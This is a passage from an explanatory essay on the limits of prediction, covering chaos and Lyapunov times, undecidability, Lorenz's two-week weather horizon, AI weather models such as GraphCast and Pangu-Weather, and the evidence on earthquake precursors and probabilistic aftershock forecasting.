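The inner planets are chaotic, but an error of one kilometre in the Earth's position would take more than 90 million years to grow as large as the distance to the Sun. Over a century, chaos increases the error by about 0.002%, so it doesn't prevent us from predicting where the Earth will be. Nor does it prevent us from predicting the slow churning of the Earth's mantle over that time. Whether chaos limits a prediction depends on how the Lyapunov time compares with the period a person needs to plan for.

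Large features of a chaotic system can stay predictable for much longer than its Lyapunov time. In the air near the ground, the Lyapunov time is about a fiftieth of a second, but in Bandak's model a kilometre-wide eddy stays predictable for many minutes. The Lyapunov time describes only how fast extremely small errors grow, which in turbulence depends on the smallest and fastest eddies. Once an error is larger than those eddies, its growth slows to the pace of the larger ones.

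To describe this, Valadão and colleagues use the finite-size Lyapunov exponent, which gives the growth rate of an error of a particular size. They let an error δ grow until it is r times larger, for example twice as large, and average the time τ this takes over many trials. The exponent is then

λ(δ) = ln r / ⟨τ(δ)⟩,

where the angle brackets stand for the average. In turbulence it is roughly ε/δ² for errors larger than the motion of the smallest eddies, so an error ten times larger grows a hundred times more slowly. With Bandak's value for ε, a wind-speed error of 10 centimetres per second grows on a time scale of about a quarter of a second, and an error of 1 metre per second on a time scale of about 25 seconds.

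### Irreducibility and undecidability

People sometimes confuse chaos with two limits that come from the theory of computation. They have different causes, and different things would remove them.

| Limit | What stops the forecaster | Would unlimited computing remove it? | Would exact knowledge of the starting state remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaos | Small errors grow | No | Yes, if no noise arrived later |
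| Computational irreducibility | There is no shortcut past working through every step | Yes | No |
| Undecidability | No general method can answer certain questions about an endless future | No | No |

Some processes have shortcuts. For example, a single division gives the position of a clock's second hand after a million ticks, so nobody needs to count them. A process is computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut and the only way to learn the result is to go through all the steps. This idea is hard to define precisely. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) points out that the fastest program for any one finite result simply prints that result. Speed also depends on the type of computer. A simple machine with one memory tape needs about l² steps to check whether a string of l letters is a palindrome, while a machine with two tapes needs only about l.

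Irreducibility doesn't stop a forecaster from running through the steps faster than nature does. It is no obstacle for a computer with unlimited speed, but it can require a great deal of computation on real machines. A cubic metre of air contains more than 10²⁵ molecules, and no existing computer could follow them all. Forecasters therefore leave out most of the detail, which introduces errors that grow.

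Undecidability is a more extreme limit on prediction than chaos, because it applies even if an observer knows the starting state exactly. In the 1930s, Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell, for every possible computer program, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Some physical systems can imitate any computer. *Towards a Fluid computer* (2024) describes a moving particle whose starting position encodes a program. The particle enters a certain region if and only if that program stops, so no general method can tell, for every starting position, whether the particle will ever enter the region. *Biological arrow of time* (2024) cites Moore's 1990 result that a system needs only three degrees of freedom to imitate a computer in this way.

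A large enough computer can simulate a fixed period to settle a question such as whether a dam will hold for the next 50 years, provided that the starting data are good enough. The undecidability proofs assume unlimited time and memory, as *Physical unknowables* notes, so they don't make floods or storms undecidable in any way that matters to a town. The proofs also need unrealistic precision. According to *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018), imitating a computer with n symbols of memory takes a precision of roughly 2⁻ⁿ. A particle on a one-metre line, located to within the width of an atom, could therefore store only about 33 binary symbols.

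Noise makes undecidability even less of a threat. Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2012), in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*, studied systems that move in discrete steps within a limited space. Without noise, some of these systems have long-run statistics that no program can calculate. Braverman and colleagues proved that when each step also includes a small random displacement, a program can calculate the statistics for almost any strength of noise. They conjecture that noise removes this kind of non-computability from all systems with a finite number of dimensions. Every hazard on Earth is subject to noise, so forecasts are much more likely to fail because of chaos than because of undecidability.

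### What remains predictable

Noise that ruins a detailed forecast can also make long-run behaviour easier to calculate. Braverman and colleagues give the example of weather forecasters, who may not know whether it will rain on Wednesday but can give a fairly accurate range of temperatures for 1 September next year.

Some quantities don't become uncertain at all. In Heninger's idealised game, the ball loses no energy when it bounces, so its speed is the same after a thousand bounces as at the start, even though nobody could predict its position. Averages over many parts can be almost as reliable. No one can predict which air molecules in a pressure vessel will collide, but engineers can calculate the pressure on its walls very accurately, because the pressure depends on the combined effect of enormous numbers of collisions.

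Turbulent flows have this kind of regularity too. In Bandak's simulations, the speed of an eddy at a given moment varied from run to run, but the proportion of runs with each speed settled into a fixed pattern, which was the same for both kinds of noise the researchers tried. Eyink and Goldenfeld conclude that forecasts for such systems should aim to give the probabilities of different outcomes rather than a single certain future. For the river town, a superintelligence might estimate the 1-in-100-year flood more accurately.

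Heninger and Johnson describe two kinds of chaotic system in which statistics are less dependable. In a multistable system, long-run behaviour depends on how the system starts. Suppose the river could settle into either of two channels after a great flood, depending on small details of the flood. Each channel would have its own regular pattern of high water, but nobody could say in advance which pattern the town would face. In a non-stationary system, the statistics change unpredictably over time. If the odds of heavy rain drifted in this way, even a perfect analysis of the past century might give the wrong odds for the next. Some patterns can persist even then, such as the way a fluid divides its energy between large and small eddies, and a superintelligence might find others that people have missed.

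Noise doesn't necessarily solve the town's problem in the two-channel case. Braverman and colleagues show that certain kinds of noise give a system a single set of long-run statistics, because a large enough random push can eventually move it from any state to any other. But if the river changed channel only once in 10,000 years, those statistics would average over both channels, and the council would be using them to design an embankment that has to last 50 years.

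## How far ahead could the weather be forecast?

Meteorologists usually say that the weather on a particular day can be forecast at most about two weeks ahead. Beyond that, a forecast is no better than the long-run statistics for the place and season. Today's forecasts lose most of their value some days earlier, so there is still room to improve them. A superintelligence could forecast well past two weeks only if the limit comes from the models and measurements people have used so far, rather than from the atmosphere itself.

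### Lorenz's argument for a finite horizon

In a 1969 paper, Edward Lorenz made the classic argument that the atmosphere itself sets the limit. He argued that two states that differ by a small error become as different as two randomly chosen states within a finite time, "which cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". In his better-known chaos model of 1963, by contrast, errors follow the exponential law, so better measurements always extend the forecast. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, calls the 1969 result the real butterfly effect, since it is what Lorenz had in mind when he asked in 1972 whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas.

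The argument relies on the fact that weather contains motions of many sizes. A low-pressure system a thousand kilometres across contains clouds, and each cloud contains smaller eddies. Lorenz noted that errors in the position and strength of low-pressure systems double about every three days, while errors in single clouds double faster, and errors in eddies faster still. Suppose a forecaster knows all the large motions perfectly and is wrong only about the smallest ones:

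1. The errors soon ruin the forecast of the smallest motions.
2. The smallest motions push on motions twice their size, so the errors spread to these too, which takes longer.
3. The same thing happens at each larger size, until the errors reach the low-pressure systems.

Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019), in *Atmospheric predictability*, set out the mathematics. Let T be the time that the last step takes, in which errors spread to the largest motions from motions half their size. Lorenz found that each step takes about 2^(−2/3), or 0.63, times as long as the next step up. The total time is therefore

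T × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + 0.63³ + …) = T / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7 T.

The total never exceeds 2.7 T, however small the motions in which the errors begin. If T is five days, for example, the horizon is 13.5 days. Errors that start in motions 4 km across take ten steps, or 13.4 days, to reach motions 4,000 km across. Removing every error smaller than 4 km would add only about three hours to the forecast.

Each improvement therefore adds less time than the one before, unlike under the exponential law. Palmer illustrates this with weather models, which divide the atmosphere into grid boxes and treat the air inside each box as uniform. The best global models use boxes about 10 km wide. Suppose that such a model gives good forecasts for seven days, and that halving the width of the boxes adds 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days, and no number of halvings brings the total above 14. Palmer made each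 gain half the previous term to keep the sums simple, which is why his total is twice the first term instead of 2.7 times.

### Does the atmosphere meet Lorenz's condition?

The ratio of 0.63 depends on how the atmosphere divides its energy of motion between large and small scales. Physicists describe this with a spectrum E(k), where k is the wavenumber, which is larger for smaller motions. Over a range of sizes, E(k) is roughly proportional to k^(−p), so a larger p means that small motions have a smaller share of the energy. Leung and colleagues point out that k and E(k) can combine in only one way to give a time:

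t(k) ∝ 1/√(k³E(k)) ∝ k^(−(3−p)/2).

Lorenz used p = 5/3, which makes the exponent −2/3 and gives his ratio. If p is 3, the exponent is zero, so every step takes equally long and the sum has no limit. *Upscale and downscale error growth* (2017), a set of slides from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), gives the resulting condition that the horizon is finite when p is less than 3.

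According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to Lorenz's model is that he used a spectral slope of 5/3, while a slope of 3 fits theory and observation better for motions the size of weather systems. Smaller motions do have the shallower slope. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) put the change between the two slopes at about 400 km.

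The objection affects the length of the horizon more than its existence. Going from 4,000 km to 400 km takes only a little over three halvings. If each takes the same time, the total is longer than Lorenz's sum but still finite, because the halvings below 400 km take less and less time. Leung and colleagues also found signs of a finite horizon when p is 3 throughout. In Lorenz's own model, the exponent was −0.05, which they concede is only marginally different from zero, and in a fuller simulation it was −0.24.

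A second objection comes from pure mathematics. Lorenz's model describes a flow in two dimensions, and mathematicians have proved that errors in the standard equations for such a flow obey

error at time t ≤ L × initial error,

where L depends on how long the forecast runs but not on the size of the initial error. A small enough initial error would then allow a good forecast of any length, which seems to contradict Lorenz. Leung and colleagues reconcile the two results. When p is less than 3, L gets larger as a simulation includes finer detail, and it stops growing only once the simulation includes the tiny motions that viscosity smooths out. The unlimited horizon therefore exists on paper, but using it would require knowing the whole atmosphere at that scale.

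Real air moves in three dimensions, and Palmer says that no one knows whether the three-dimensional equations have a strictly finite horizon. The question is related to an unsolved Millennium Prize problem set by the Clay Mathematics Institute. *The real butterfly effect* (2014) finds support for Lorenz in simulations and in records of operational forecasts, at least for errors much smaller than a weather system but much larger than the scale at which viscosity dominates. In practice, errors in this range are the ones that matter to any forecaster, however capable.

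The effect also varies from day to day, so the two-week figure is an average. Forecasters typically run about 50 forecasts, called an ensemble, from slightly different starting states. When the forecasts stay close together, the weather is more predictable than usual. A superintelligence could use the same method to estimate how far ahead it can forecast on a particular day.

*Butterfly effects*, a letter in Physics Today replying to Palmer, argues that viscosity would damp out a butterfly's flap before it could cause a tornado. But forecasters also fail to observe many individual clouds and gusts, which are too large for viscosity to damp out this way.

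### Estimates of the limit

The two-week figure is older than Lorenz's 1969 paper. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, in which errors in an early global model doubled every five days. They also review more recent estimates:

| Study | Method | Estimated limit |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (2019) | Make the initial error of current forecasts ten times smaller | About 15 days in the midlatitudes |
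| Judt (2018, 2020) and Selz (2019) | Start detailed simulations from almost identical states and see when they differ completely | 17 days in the midlatitudes, more than 20 in the tropics |
| Buizza and Leutbecher (2015) | Combine many forecasts in an ensemble | About 23 days |

The 23-day estimate is for an easier task. Leung and colleagues attribute most of the extra range to averaging the forecast over time and to slowly changing parts of the climate system. Such a forecast might say that the second half of the month will be wetter than usual without naming the wet days. The other two estimates are closer to what a river town would need for an evacuation, but they come from simulations, so their accuracy depends on how realistically the simulations reproduce the growth of errors.

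Meteorologists usually measure the two-week limit using an unusually predictable quantity, the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals. This height, around 5.5 km, shows where the large areas of high and low pressure are. *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (Kieu, 2024) cites much shorter ranges for other quantities: one or two days for rainfall from thunderstorms and other medium-sized systems, and one to three days after the storm reaches its peak for the intensity of a tropical cyclone (a hurricane or typhoon).

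If these ranges are right, a superintelligence might tell the river town ten days ahead that a deep low-pressure system was likely to arrive. But it might not be able to predict until a day or two beforehand whether the heaviest rain would fall in the town's valley or the next one. The town could use the early forecast to check its pumps and put crews on standby, but not to decide which streets to clear.

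### What better starting data would buy

Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) say in *HealDA* that forecast errors roughly double each day. If errors always doubled at that rate, making the starting state ten times more accurate would extend the forecast by about 3.3 days (log₂ 10). The real gain is probably smaller, because in Lorenz's argument smaller errors double faster.

Instruments don't measure the whole atmosphere, so every six hours forecasting centres estimate its state by combining millions of readings from satellites, aircraft, balloons and ground stations with a recent short-range forecast. This process, called data assimilation, accounts for about 40% of the computing ECMWF uses for operational forecasting.

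HealDA is an AI system that estimates the state of the atmosphere in less than a second on a single chip. It uses 24 hours of observations, about 10 million measurements. Gupta and colleagues trained it to match ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which combines old observations with a physics-based model. HealDA's estimates have about twice the error that the researchers attribute to ERA5 itself. Since errors double daily, this should shorten the forecast range by about one day. When the researchers fed HealDA's estimates to several existing AI weather models, the forecasts lost slightly less than a day of range compared with forecasts that started from ERA5.

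HealDA is much faster than the conventional method but not more accurate. It uses fewer kinds of instrument than forecasting centres do, so the comparison doesn't show how much information a superintelligence could extract from the full set of instruments.

Gupta and colleagues equate a 24-hour improvement with a decade of traditional model development, so a gain of 3.3 days would be worth about 33 years. They also warn that small choices in scoring, such as which reconstruction of the weather is treated as the truth, can shift a model's apparent skill by 12 to 24 hours. A claimed gain of one day may therefore reflect how the developers scored their system.

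### Thirty-day forecasts, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim tested the two-week limit by working backwards from weather that had already happened. They used GraphCast, an AI model that learned from ERA5 how the atmosphere changes over six hours and makes longer forecasts by repeating six-hour steps. For each starting time, they:

1. ran a two-day forecast from the ERA5 starting state;
2. compared it with what ERA5 showed had happened next;
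3. calculated how a small change to each starting value would affect the error, and adjusted all the values to reduce it;
4. repeated this up to 100 times, then lengthened the forecast by three days and continued, until it covered 14 days.

They did this for midnight and noon (Greenwich time) on every day of 2020, or 732 starting times. The adjustments cut the squared error of the ten-day forecast by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. An 86% cut in squared error means the typical error shrank by about 63%. The adjusted forecasts stayed more accurate than the originals until about day 30.

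For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim extended the adjustment to 32 days. They scored these forecasts by the correlation between the predicted and actual departures from normal weather. Forecasters consider a forecast useful if this correlation is at least about 0.6. For the 500-hectopascal height, it stayed above that level for 27.5 days.

Vonich and Hakim chose the starting states by looking at the weather that followed, so these results are not forecasts in the ordinary sense. A forecaster doesn't have that later weather, and couldn't reuse an earlier correction either, because the corrections to wind and temperature lost most of their resemblance to each other within about a day and a half. Applying the year's average correction to every forecast reduced the error by only 1–2%.

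Precision is another obstacle. Longer forecasts needed finer adjustments to the starting state, and to go beyond 14 days Vonich and Hakim had to increase the precision of their arithmetic from about 7 significant figures to about 16. No network of instruments measures the air to even 7 figures, so a superintelligence that knew such a starting state existed would still have no way to find it in time.

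It is also unclear whether the adjustments brought the starting states closer to the real atmosphere. They could have improved the forecasts by compensating for flaws in GraphCast instead.

To check, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, an AI model with a different design. Its squared error fell by 21% on day four, when it improved most, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Some of its forecasts got worse. Pangu-Weather may have improved less partly because it uses a finer grid and takes in the atmosphere's state at only one of the two times that GraphCast uses. Some of the adjustments also seem to correct real errors in ERA5. On average, the adjustments strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and other studies suggest that ERA5 makes this circulation too weak.

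### Separating bad data from a bad model

A follow-up by Vonich and Hakim (2026), *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, tried to separate errors in the starting state from errors in the model. For 36 starting dates in 2017, they left the starting state alone and made small adjustments to GraphCast, again with hindsight. This reduced the ten-day forecast error by 76%, compared with 79% for adjusting only the starting state and 80% for adjusting both. The adjustments worked about equally well, so we can't tell from a good fit whether the original forecast failed because of its data or its model.

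They then used Pangu-Weather as a check. The program could change the starting state only if the change improved both models' forecasts. Otherwise it could change only GraphCast. The table shows how much the new starting states reduced errors in the 500-hectopascal height over days one to ten, with GraphCast itself unchanged.

| Starting states | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted for GraphCast alone | 79% | 14% |
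| Adjusted with Pangu-Weather as referee | 31% | 21% |

The gap between the models shrank from 64 percentage points (before rounding) to 10, so much of GraphCast's original improvement was probably specific to GraphCast. The improvement that both models share better shows how much a more accurate starting state helps. If errors double daily, cutting them by 21% adds about eight hours of range, though it would add more late in a forecast, when errors grow more slowly. Even this shared improvement depended on hindsight, and both models could have inherited the same flaws from ERA5.

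Vonich and Hakim first took their 30-day result as evidence that large weather patterns are predictable for much longer than two weeks, but they were less certain after a follow-up study. When they allowed a separate adjustment to GraphCast for each day of the forecast, the error fell by 87%, but the extra freedom also made it easier to fit one particular stretch of weather without learning anything general. They say they can't tell where meaningful correction ends and this overfitting begins. A longer horizon remains possible, but the 30-day result isn't good evidence that a superintelligence could forecast a month ahead.

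### The missing butterfly effect

AI weather models such as GraphCast seem to lack the process that produces Lorenz's limit. This is another reason not to judge how far ahead the weather can be forecast by how long GraphCast's forecasts stay accurate.

Palmer describes Selz and Craig's 2023 experiment, which first showed this. They ran pairs of forecasts whose starting states differed by a typical measurement error, then pairs whose starting states differed by a thousandth as much. In a physics-based model, the tiny differences grew very quickly at first because small motions amplified them. This rapid early growth didn't happen in Pangu-Weather. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a second study by Selz and Craig found it was also missing in AI models with very different designs.

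If Pangu-Weather is right on this point, ever better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely, as in Lorenz's 1963 model. Vonich and Hakim suggest that the AI models might be right, and that small errors affect large weather patterns less than meteorologists believe. Durran and Gingrich (2014) offer some support from a physics-based model, in which regional forecasts may often be limited by errors in the large-scale pattern rather than by errors spreading up from the smallest scales. But an AI model can't show that small motions don't matter if its training data didn't include them.

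Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the missing effect to this gap in the training data. ERA5 comes from a model with a resolution of about 31 km, and AI models typically learn from ERA5 snapshots 6 to 24 hours apart. An AI model can learn from such data how clouds and gusts affect the large-scale pattern on average, but not how quickly errors grow in individual ones.

They tested the idea on Lorenz 96, a simple set of equations in which 8 slow variables stand for large weather patterns and 256 fast ones for small motions. They trained 12 neural networks on different amounts of detail. Networks trained on only the slow variables at widely spaced times forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. Networks trained on the full detail showed rapid error growth, much like that in the true equations, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. Since all 12 networks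 had the same design, the training data must have caused the difference.

Pangu-Weather allows a similar test, because its developers released four versions that advance the weather in steps of 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. With 24-hour steps, tiny differences grew slowly and forecasts of the 500-hectopascal height stayed useful for 9.3 days. With 1-hour steps, tiny differences grew almost as quickly as in a physics-based model, and the forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days.

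The 1-hour version may also lose skill because it takes 24 times as many steps to cover each day, and each step can add errors of its own. Kieu found that a simple AI model forecast much better when it jumped straight to the required day than when it got there in small steps. In Lorenz 96, however, networks trained without the fast variables didn't develop the rapid error growth even with the shortest steps, so small steps alone don't seem to produce it. Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim to have restored the real butterfly effect in Pangu-Weather. They note that the 1-hour version generates small-scale motion that ERA5 barely contains, which may mean something is wrong with it.

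Chen and colleagues compared four newer AI models that produce ensembles of forecasts with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. In all four, errors spread from smaller to larger scales, as Lorenz's argument requires. But the models failed to reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors, which agrees with the earlier findings.

But the evidence for that failure is weaker than it sounds. In three of the models, forecasts of motions 400 km across already differed about as much as they could, so the differences had little room to grow. The clearest failure was in NeuralGCM, a hybrid of physics and AI. Its initial differences were more than ten times smaller and should have grown quickly, but they shrank. However, motions of 400 km are close to the smallest that NeuralGCM can represent. The test also covered only one starting date, in June 2021. It didn't vary the training data, so it can't confirm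 Hassanzadeh and colleagues' explanation.

If they are right, a superintelligence might forecast large weather patterns best by ignoring most small-scale detail and learning only its average effect. This would avoid some of the errors that detailed models introduce, but small motions in the real atmosphere would still change the large ones. To learn how far ahead it could forecast, it would need simulations or observations that include those small motions.

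### What AI has changed in everyday forecasting

Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that leading forecasting centres are bringing AI models into operational use. ECMWF, for example, has AIFS and a version of it that produces ensembles. On many common measures of skill, AI models now outperform the best physics-based models for forecasts of a few days to two weeks, using a tiny fraction of the computation. Chen and colleagues estimate that they are 10,000 to 100,000 times faster.

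By an earlier estimate, forecasting from past weather alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records, because the method was to search the archive for a day that closely resembled today. AI models do it with about 40 years of records because they learn general patterns of change and don't need a close match. This is a reason to expect more from a superintelligence, since a better method made it possible to learn much more from existing records than experts had thought possible. But AI models haven't overturned the two-week limit. The 24-hour version of Pangu-Weather gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days by the usual standard.

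AI forecasting also still depends on physics-based models. These help produce both the reconstructions of past weather from which AI models learn and the starting states for most AI forecasts, according to *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026). In an early attempt to do without a physics-based starting state, Gupta and colleagues combined HealDA with an AI ensemble model. Its forecasts trailed ECMWF's physics-based ensemble by less than 24 hours of lead time.

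AI models can already forecast a tropical cyclone's track better than its intensity. The track depends largely on the large-scale winds around the storm. Intensity depends more on processes near the storm's centre, which are too small for a global model with a grid of 25 to 30 km to represent fully. Beucler and colleagues compared forecasts of Typhoon Saola in 2023 from Pangu-Weather and from GenCast, an AI ensemble model. Both gave broadly realistic tracks for the first few days but forecast the storm's intensity poorly. ERA5 itself represents cyclone intensity poorly, so models trained on it lack accurate examples to learn from.

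A small additional program recovered much of the missing skill. It estimated the typhoon's maximum wind speed and central pressure from the conditions in the surrounding air, which the AI models had forecast reasonably well. The forecasts already contained useful information about intensity that nobody had extracted, and a superintelligence might well extract more. But this is only one storm, and by the estimate Kieu cites, a cyclone's intensity is predictable for only one to three days after its peak. A coastal town might learn early that a cyclone was approaching, but have to prepare for a range of wind speeds until shortly before landfall.

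## Can earthquakes be predicted, or only their odds?

Seismologists know which regions are likely to have large earthquakes, and after one strikes they can estimate how the odds of another change from day to day. They can't predict when a particular large earthquake will happen. A basic problem is that they have no good estimate of the current state of a fault. Weather forecasters do have a good estimate of the state of the atmosphere, and chaos still ruins their forecasts within about two weeks.

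### What happens inside a fault

Friction holds the two sides of a fault together while the slow movement of the Earth's plates builds up stress. An earthquake starts when the stress on some patch of the fault exceeds the patch's strength. Both stress and strength vary from place to place along the fault, and instruments at the surface cannot measure either in detail, because the patch is often many kilometres underground.

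AI Impacts adds that stress builds slowly on a fault but the rock breaks quickly, so a small error about the slow process becomes a large error in the predicted date. If a fault takes 375 years to reach its breaking point, and seismologists misjudge that point by 1%, their predicted date is wrong by almost four years.

Predicting the magnitude also requires knowing how far the rupture will spread. When a patch of the fault slips, it adds stress to the patches around it. The rupture keeps spreading if those patches are close to breaking and stops if they are strong enough. Most ruptures stop early. Under the Gutenberg–Richter law, earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude, so of every thousand that reach magnitude 4, about one reaches magnitude 7.

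Seismologists disagree about whether large earthquakes start differently from small ones. One hypothesis is that a large earthquake needs a preparation phase, such as slow slip that speeds up over hours or days. Good enough instruments could detect this phase, and seismologists might be able to infer the coming earthquake's size from it. The other hypothesis is that large and small earthquakes start in the same way, and the size depends on the conditions the rupture encounters as it spreads. In that case, no precursor would reveal the size, however good the instruments.

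An intermediate case is also possible, in which slow slip comes before earthquakes of every size. Slow slip would then be a sign that an earthquake was coming, but most of those earthquakes would be too small to matter.

Even without a precursor, prediction might be possible in principle. A forecaster who knew the stress and strength of every patch of a fault could calculate where a rupture would stop, but that would require far more information than anyone has.

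### The case against prediction

Geller, Jackson and colleagues made the best-known case against prediction in their 1997 paper *Earthquakes Cannot Be Predicted*. They argued that the Earth's crust is in a state of self-organised criticality, which is usually illustrated with a pile of sand that grows one grain at a time. Once the pile's sides are steep enough, the next grain may move a few others or set off an avalanche, depending on how thousands of grains are arranged. Similarly, they wrote, any small earthquake has some chance of growing into a large one. Whether it does depends on fine details throughout a large volume of rock, and nobody is likely to measure them all accurately.

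Their evidence was that, except among the very largest earthquakes, the number of earthquakes of each size follows a power law, a smooth curve on which no size stands out. Systems in a critical state typically produce such a curve. But the curve shows only how often each size occurs, so large earthquakes might still give some sign beforehand.

*How to quantify earthquake predictability?* (Zhuang and Sornette, 2026) describes a rival idea that some of the greatest earthquakes are "dragon-kings", outliers that grow by a different mechanism and might therefore be more predictable. Simulations have produced both ruptures that stop on their own and ruptures that keep growing. The evidence from real earthquakes is suggestive but not definitive, and nobody has yet confirmed the idea by forecasting future earthquakes.

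Geller and colleagues' other main argument was the poor record of proposed precursors. People had reported thousands, including changes in well water, electrical signals and odd animal behaviour, but generally only after the earthquake. When a group of prediction researchers set criteria for a valid precursor and asked for nominations, none of the 31 they received fully met the criteria. In *Are Earthquakes Predictable?* (1997), Kagan concluded that random noise could explain the reported cases.

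The most famous apparent success was in Haicheng, China, where a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck on 4 February 1975. Chinese seismologists said they had predicted it and that very few people died, but an official publication from 1988 gives 1,328 deaths. Geller and colleagues also point out that a swarm of small earthquakes, many of them strong enough to feel, began more than 24 hours earlier and may have driven people outdoors without any official prediction. The next year, an unpredicted earthquake killed at least 240,000 people in Tangshan.

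The experiment at Parkfield, California, tested a different method. Some seismologists thought that each section of a fault produces "characteristic" earthquakes of similar size at fairly regular intervals. Parkfield seemed to fit this pattern, and in 1985 researchers predicted an earthquake of about magnitude 6 there by 1993. It came in 2004, and the instruments already in place recorded no obvious precursor. Before then, damaging earthquakes had struck Loma Prieta, Landers, Northridge and Kobe, on faults for which nobody had issued a long-term prediction. Zhuang and Sornette now call the characteristic model an oversimplification.

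In *Cannot Earthquakes Be Predicted?*, the seismologist Max Wyss expected researchers to find out eventually how far at least some earthquakes are predictable. He compared critics of earthquake prediction to the experts of Columbus's time who said that nobody could reach India by sailing west, but the comparison doesn't show that precursors exist. Other contributors to a 1999 debate in *Nature* made the stronger argument that seismologists had too few observations and understood too little about how ruptures begin to call earthquakes inherently unpredictable.

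Geller and colleagues thought it made no practical difference whether earthquake prediction was impossible or just "fiendishly difficult", because each failure lowers the odds that the next attempt will succeed. That reasoning is sensible for deciding what research to fund, but less helpful for judging what a superintelligence could do, since it might succeed at something that is only very difficult. The failures are strong evidence against precursors that are easy to see, but much weaker evidence against faint ones that people have lacked the instruments or methods to find.

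### A faint signal in GPS data

The most ambitious recent search for a faint precursor used GPS stations, which can measure ground movements of about a centimetre. Slow slip before a single earthquake would usually be too small to see in such data, so Quentin Bletery and Jean-Mathieu Nocquet combined many earthquakes. They published the result in *Science* in 2023 and defended it in a follow-up, Bletery and Nocquet (2024), in *Do large earthquakes start with a precursory phase of slow slip?*

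They collected 3,026 GPS records from the 48 hours before 90 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more, using stations up to 500 km away. Then they:

1. calculated which way each station would move if the fault were already slipping slowly at the point where the earthquake later began;
2. measured how well the station's actual movement matched, every five minutes;
3. added up the matches from all the stations, giving less weight to noisy ones.

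The total rose during about the last two hours before the earthquakes. When the same analysis was repeated for 100,000 sets of random times, only 0.3% of the sets showed a rise as large relative to the earlier fluctuations.

Kyle Bradley and Judith Hubbard, writing in *Earthquake Insights*, proposed that the rise came from correlated noise. Errors in satellite orbits or in corrections for the atmosphere can make all the stations in a region seem to move together. When they estimated this shared movement from distant stations and subtracted it, the rise disappeared. Bletery and Nocquet confirmed this for the 31 earthquakes with enough distant stations.

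Bletery and Nocquet reply that the subtraction might also remove real slip. To check, they added an artificial signal to real noise, and the subtraction erased it. But they also report that with noise from other periods, the subtraction usually made the artificial signal easier to see, so the test shows only that the subtraction could have erased a real signal.

In another test, Bletery and Nocquet shuffled the expected movements among the stations that had recorded the same earthquake. If the rise were pure noise, shuffling should make little difference. The shuffled data matched or beat the real result 6.5% of the time, which is weaker evidence than the 0.3% from the test using random times. Even the typical shuffled result showed a rise, and they accept that much of the signal may be noise. The signal also weakens greatly without the three earthquakes that contribute most to it, but it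 became somewhat stronger relative to the earlier fluctuations when they expanded the data to 109 earthquakes. They conclude that precursory slip is plausible but unproven.

Even if the signal is real, it is an average over many earthquakes, and Bletery and Nocquet found it already knowing where each one began and which way the fault slipped. A forecaster would have to search every fault at every moment. Slow slip also happens routinely without a large earthquake following. The geophysicist Roland Bürgmann, quoted by SciTechDaily, says it isn't clear whether anyone could ever measure such slip accurately enough before a single earthquake to give a useful warning.

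### Why success in the laboratory hasn't transferred

Researchers make small artificial earthquakes by pressing blocks of rock together and forcing them to slide. The blocks repeatedly stick, then slip. Machine-learning programs can predict these slips from the faint sounds the rock makes beforehand. This shows that a fault can produce signals that help predict its failure, at least under controlled conditions.

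Real faults differ from laboratory faults in ways that make the method hard to apply. According to Bletery and Nocquet, laboratory slips consistently begin with a phase of accelerating slip, but researchers have seen possible signs of this phase before only some natural earthquakes. The phase lasts about a microsecond in experiments and computer models. It could last much longer on an uneven natural fault, but nobody knows how long.

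Natural faults also provide far less data than laboratory faults, which can go through many cycles with sensors right beside them. A natural fault may take centuries to complete one cycle, and its sensors are usually kilometres away. A superintelligence might need fewer examples than today's programs do, but for most faults it would have no detailed record of even one full cycle.

### Forecasting the odds

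Seismologists have had more success with probabilistic forecasts, mainly because earthquakes cluster. One earthquake makes others more likely nearby, and these can trigger more. The standard model of this process is ETAS (Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence). Government agencies in California, New Zealand, Italy, Japan and Switzerland have adopted it, according to *EarthquakeNPP* (Stockman, Lawson and Werner, 2024).

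In its simplest form, ETAS gives the expected rate of earthquakes at time t as

λ(t) = μ + Σ κ(mᵢ)·g(t − tᵢ).

Here μ is the background rate, and the sum adds a contribution from every past earthquake i, which had magnitude mᵢ and happened at time tᵢ. The contribution depends on two functions:

- κ(m) = A·e^(α(m − m₀)) is the number of aftershocks that an earthquake of magnitude m triggers directly, on average. It grows exponentially with magnitude. The smallest magnitude in the model is m₀.
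- g(t) = ((p − 1)/c)·(1 + t/c)^(−p) describes how the triggering fades. If p is close to 1, the rate on the tenth day is about a tenth of the rate on the first.

Seismologists estimate the constants A, α, c and p from past earthquakes. If each earthquake directly triggers ρ others on average, the long-run rate is μ/(1 − ρ). When ρ is 0.8, for example, earlier earthquakes trigger four out of every five.

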